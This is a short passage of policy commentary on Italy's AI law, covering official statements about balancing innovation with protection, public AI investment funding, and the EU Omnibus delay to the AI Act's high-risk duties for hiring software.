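The Italian government has presented its law as a way to balance technology with protection. Before the bill passed, Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary responsible for publishing, told an event organised by Adnkronos that Europe was seeking this balance with the AI Act and Italy with its own bill. He said the aim was "to create a protection" that would keep technology out of delicate and dangerous areas such as the manipulation of information. Carfagna is not known to have endorsed or disputed this position.

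She has not said how much innovation she would give up for protection, or whether she thinks the two conflict. Her remedies include nothing to help companies build AI, but this omission means little because Di Corinto had asked her about threats, and elsewhere in the interview she favoured building independent technological capacity. Ramilli answered the question about threats by calling for both a "digital constitution" of citizens' rights and investment in local firms. Law 132/2025 allows a version of that investment, up to €1 billion through an existing public venture capital fund, for companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies.

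The Omnibus, for example, gives companies that make or use hiring software sixteen more months to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties, so applicants whom that software rejects will have to wait sixteen months longer for the protection those duties provide.
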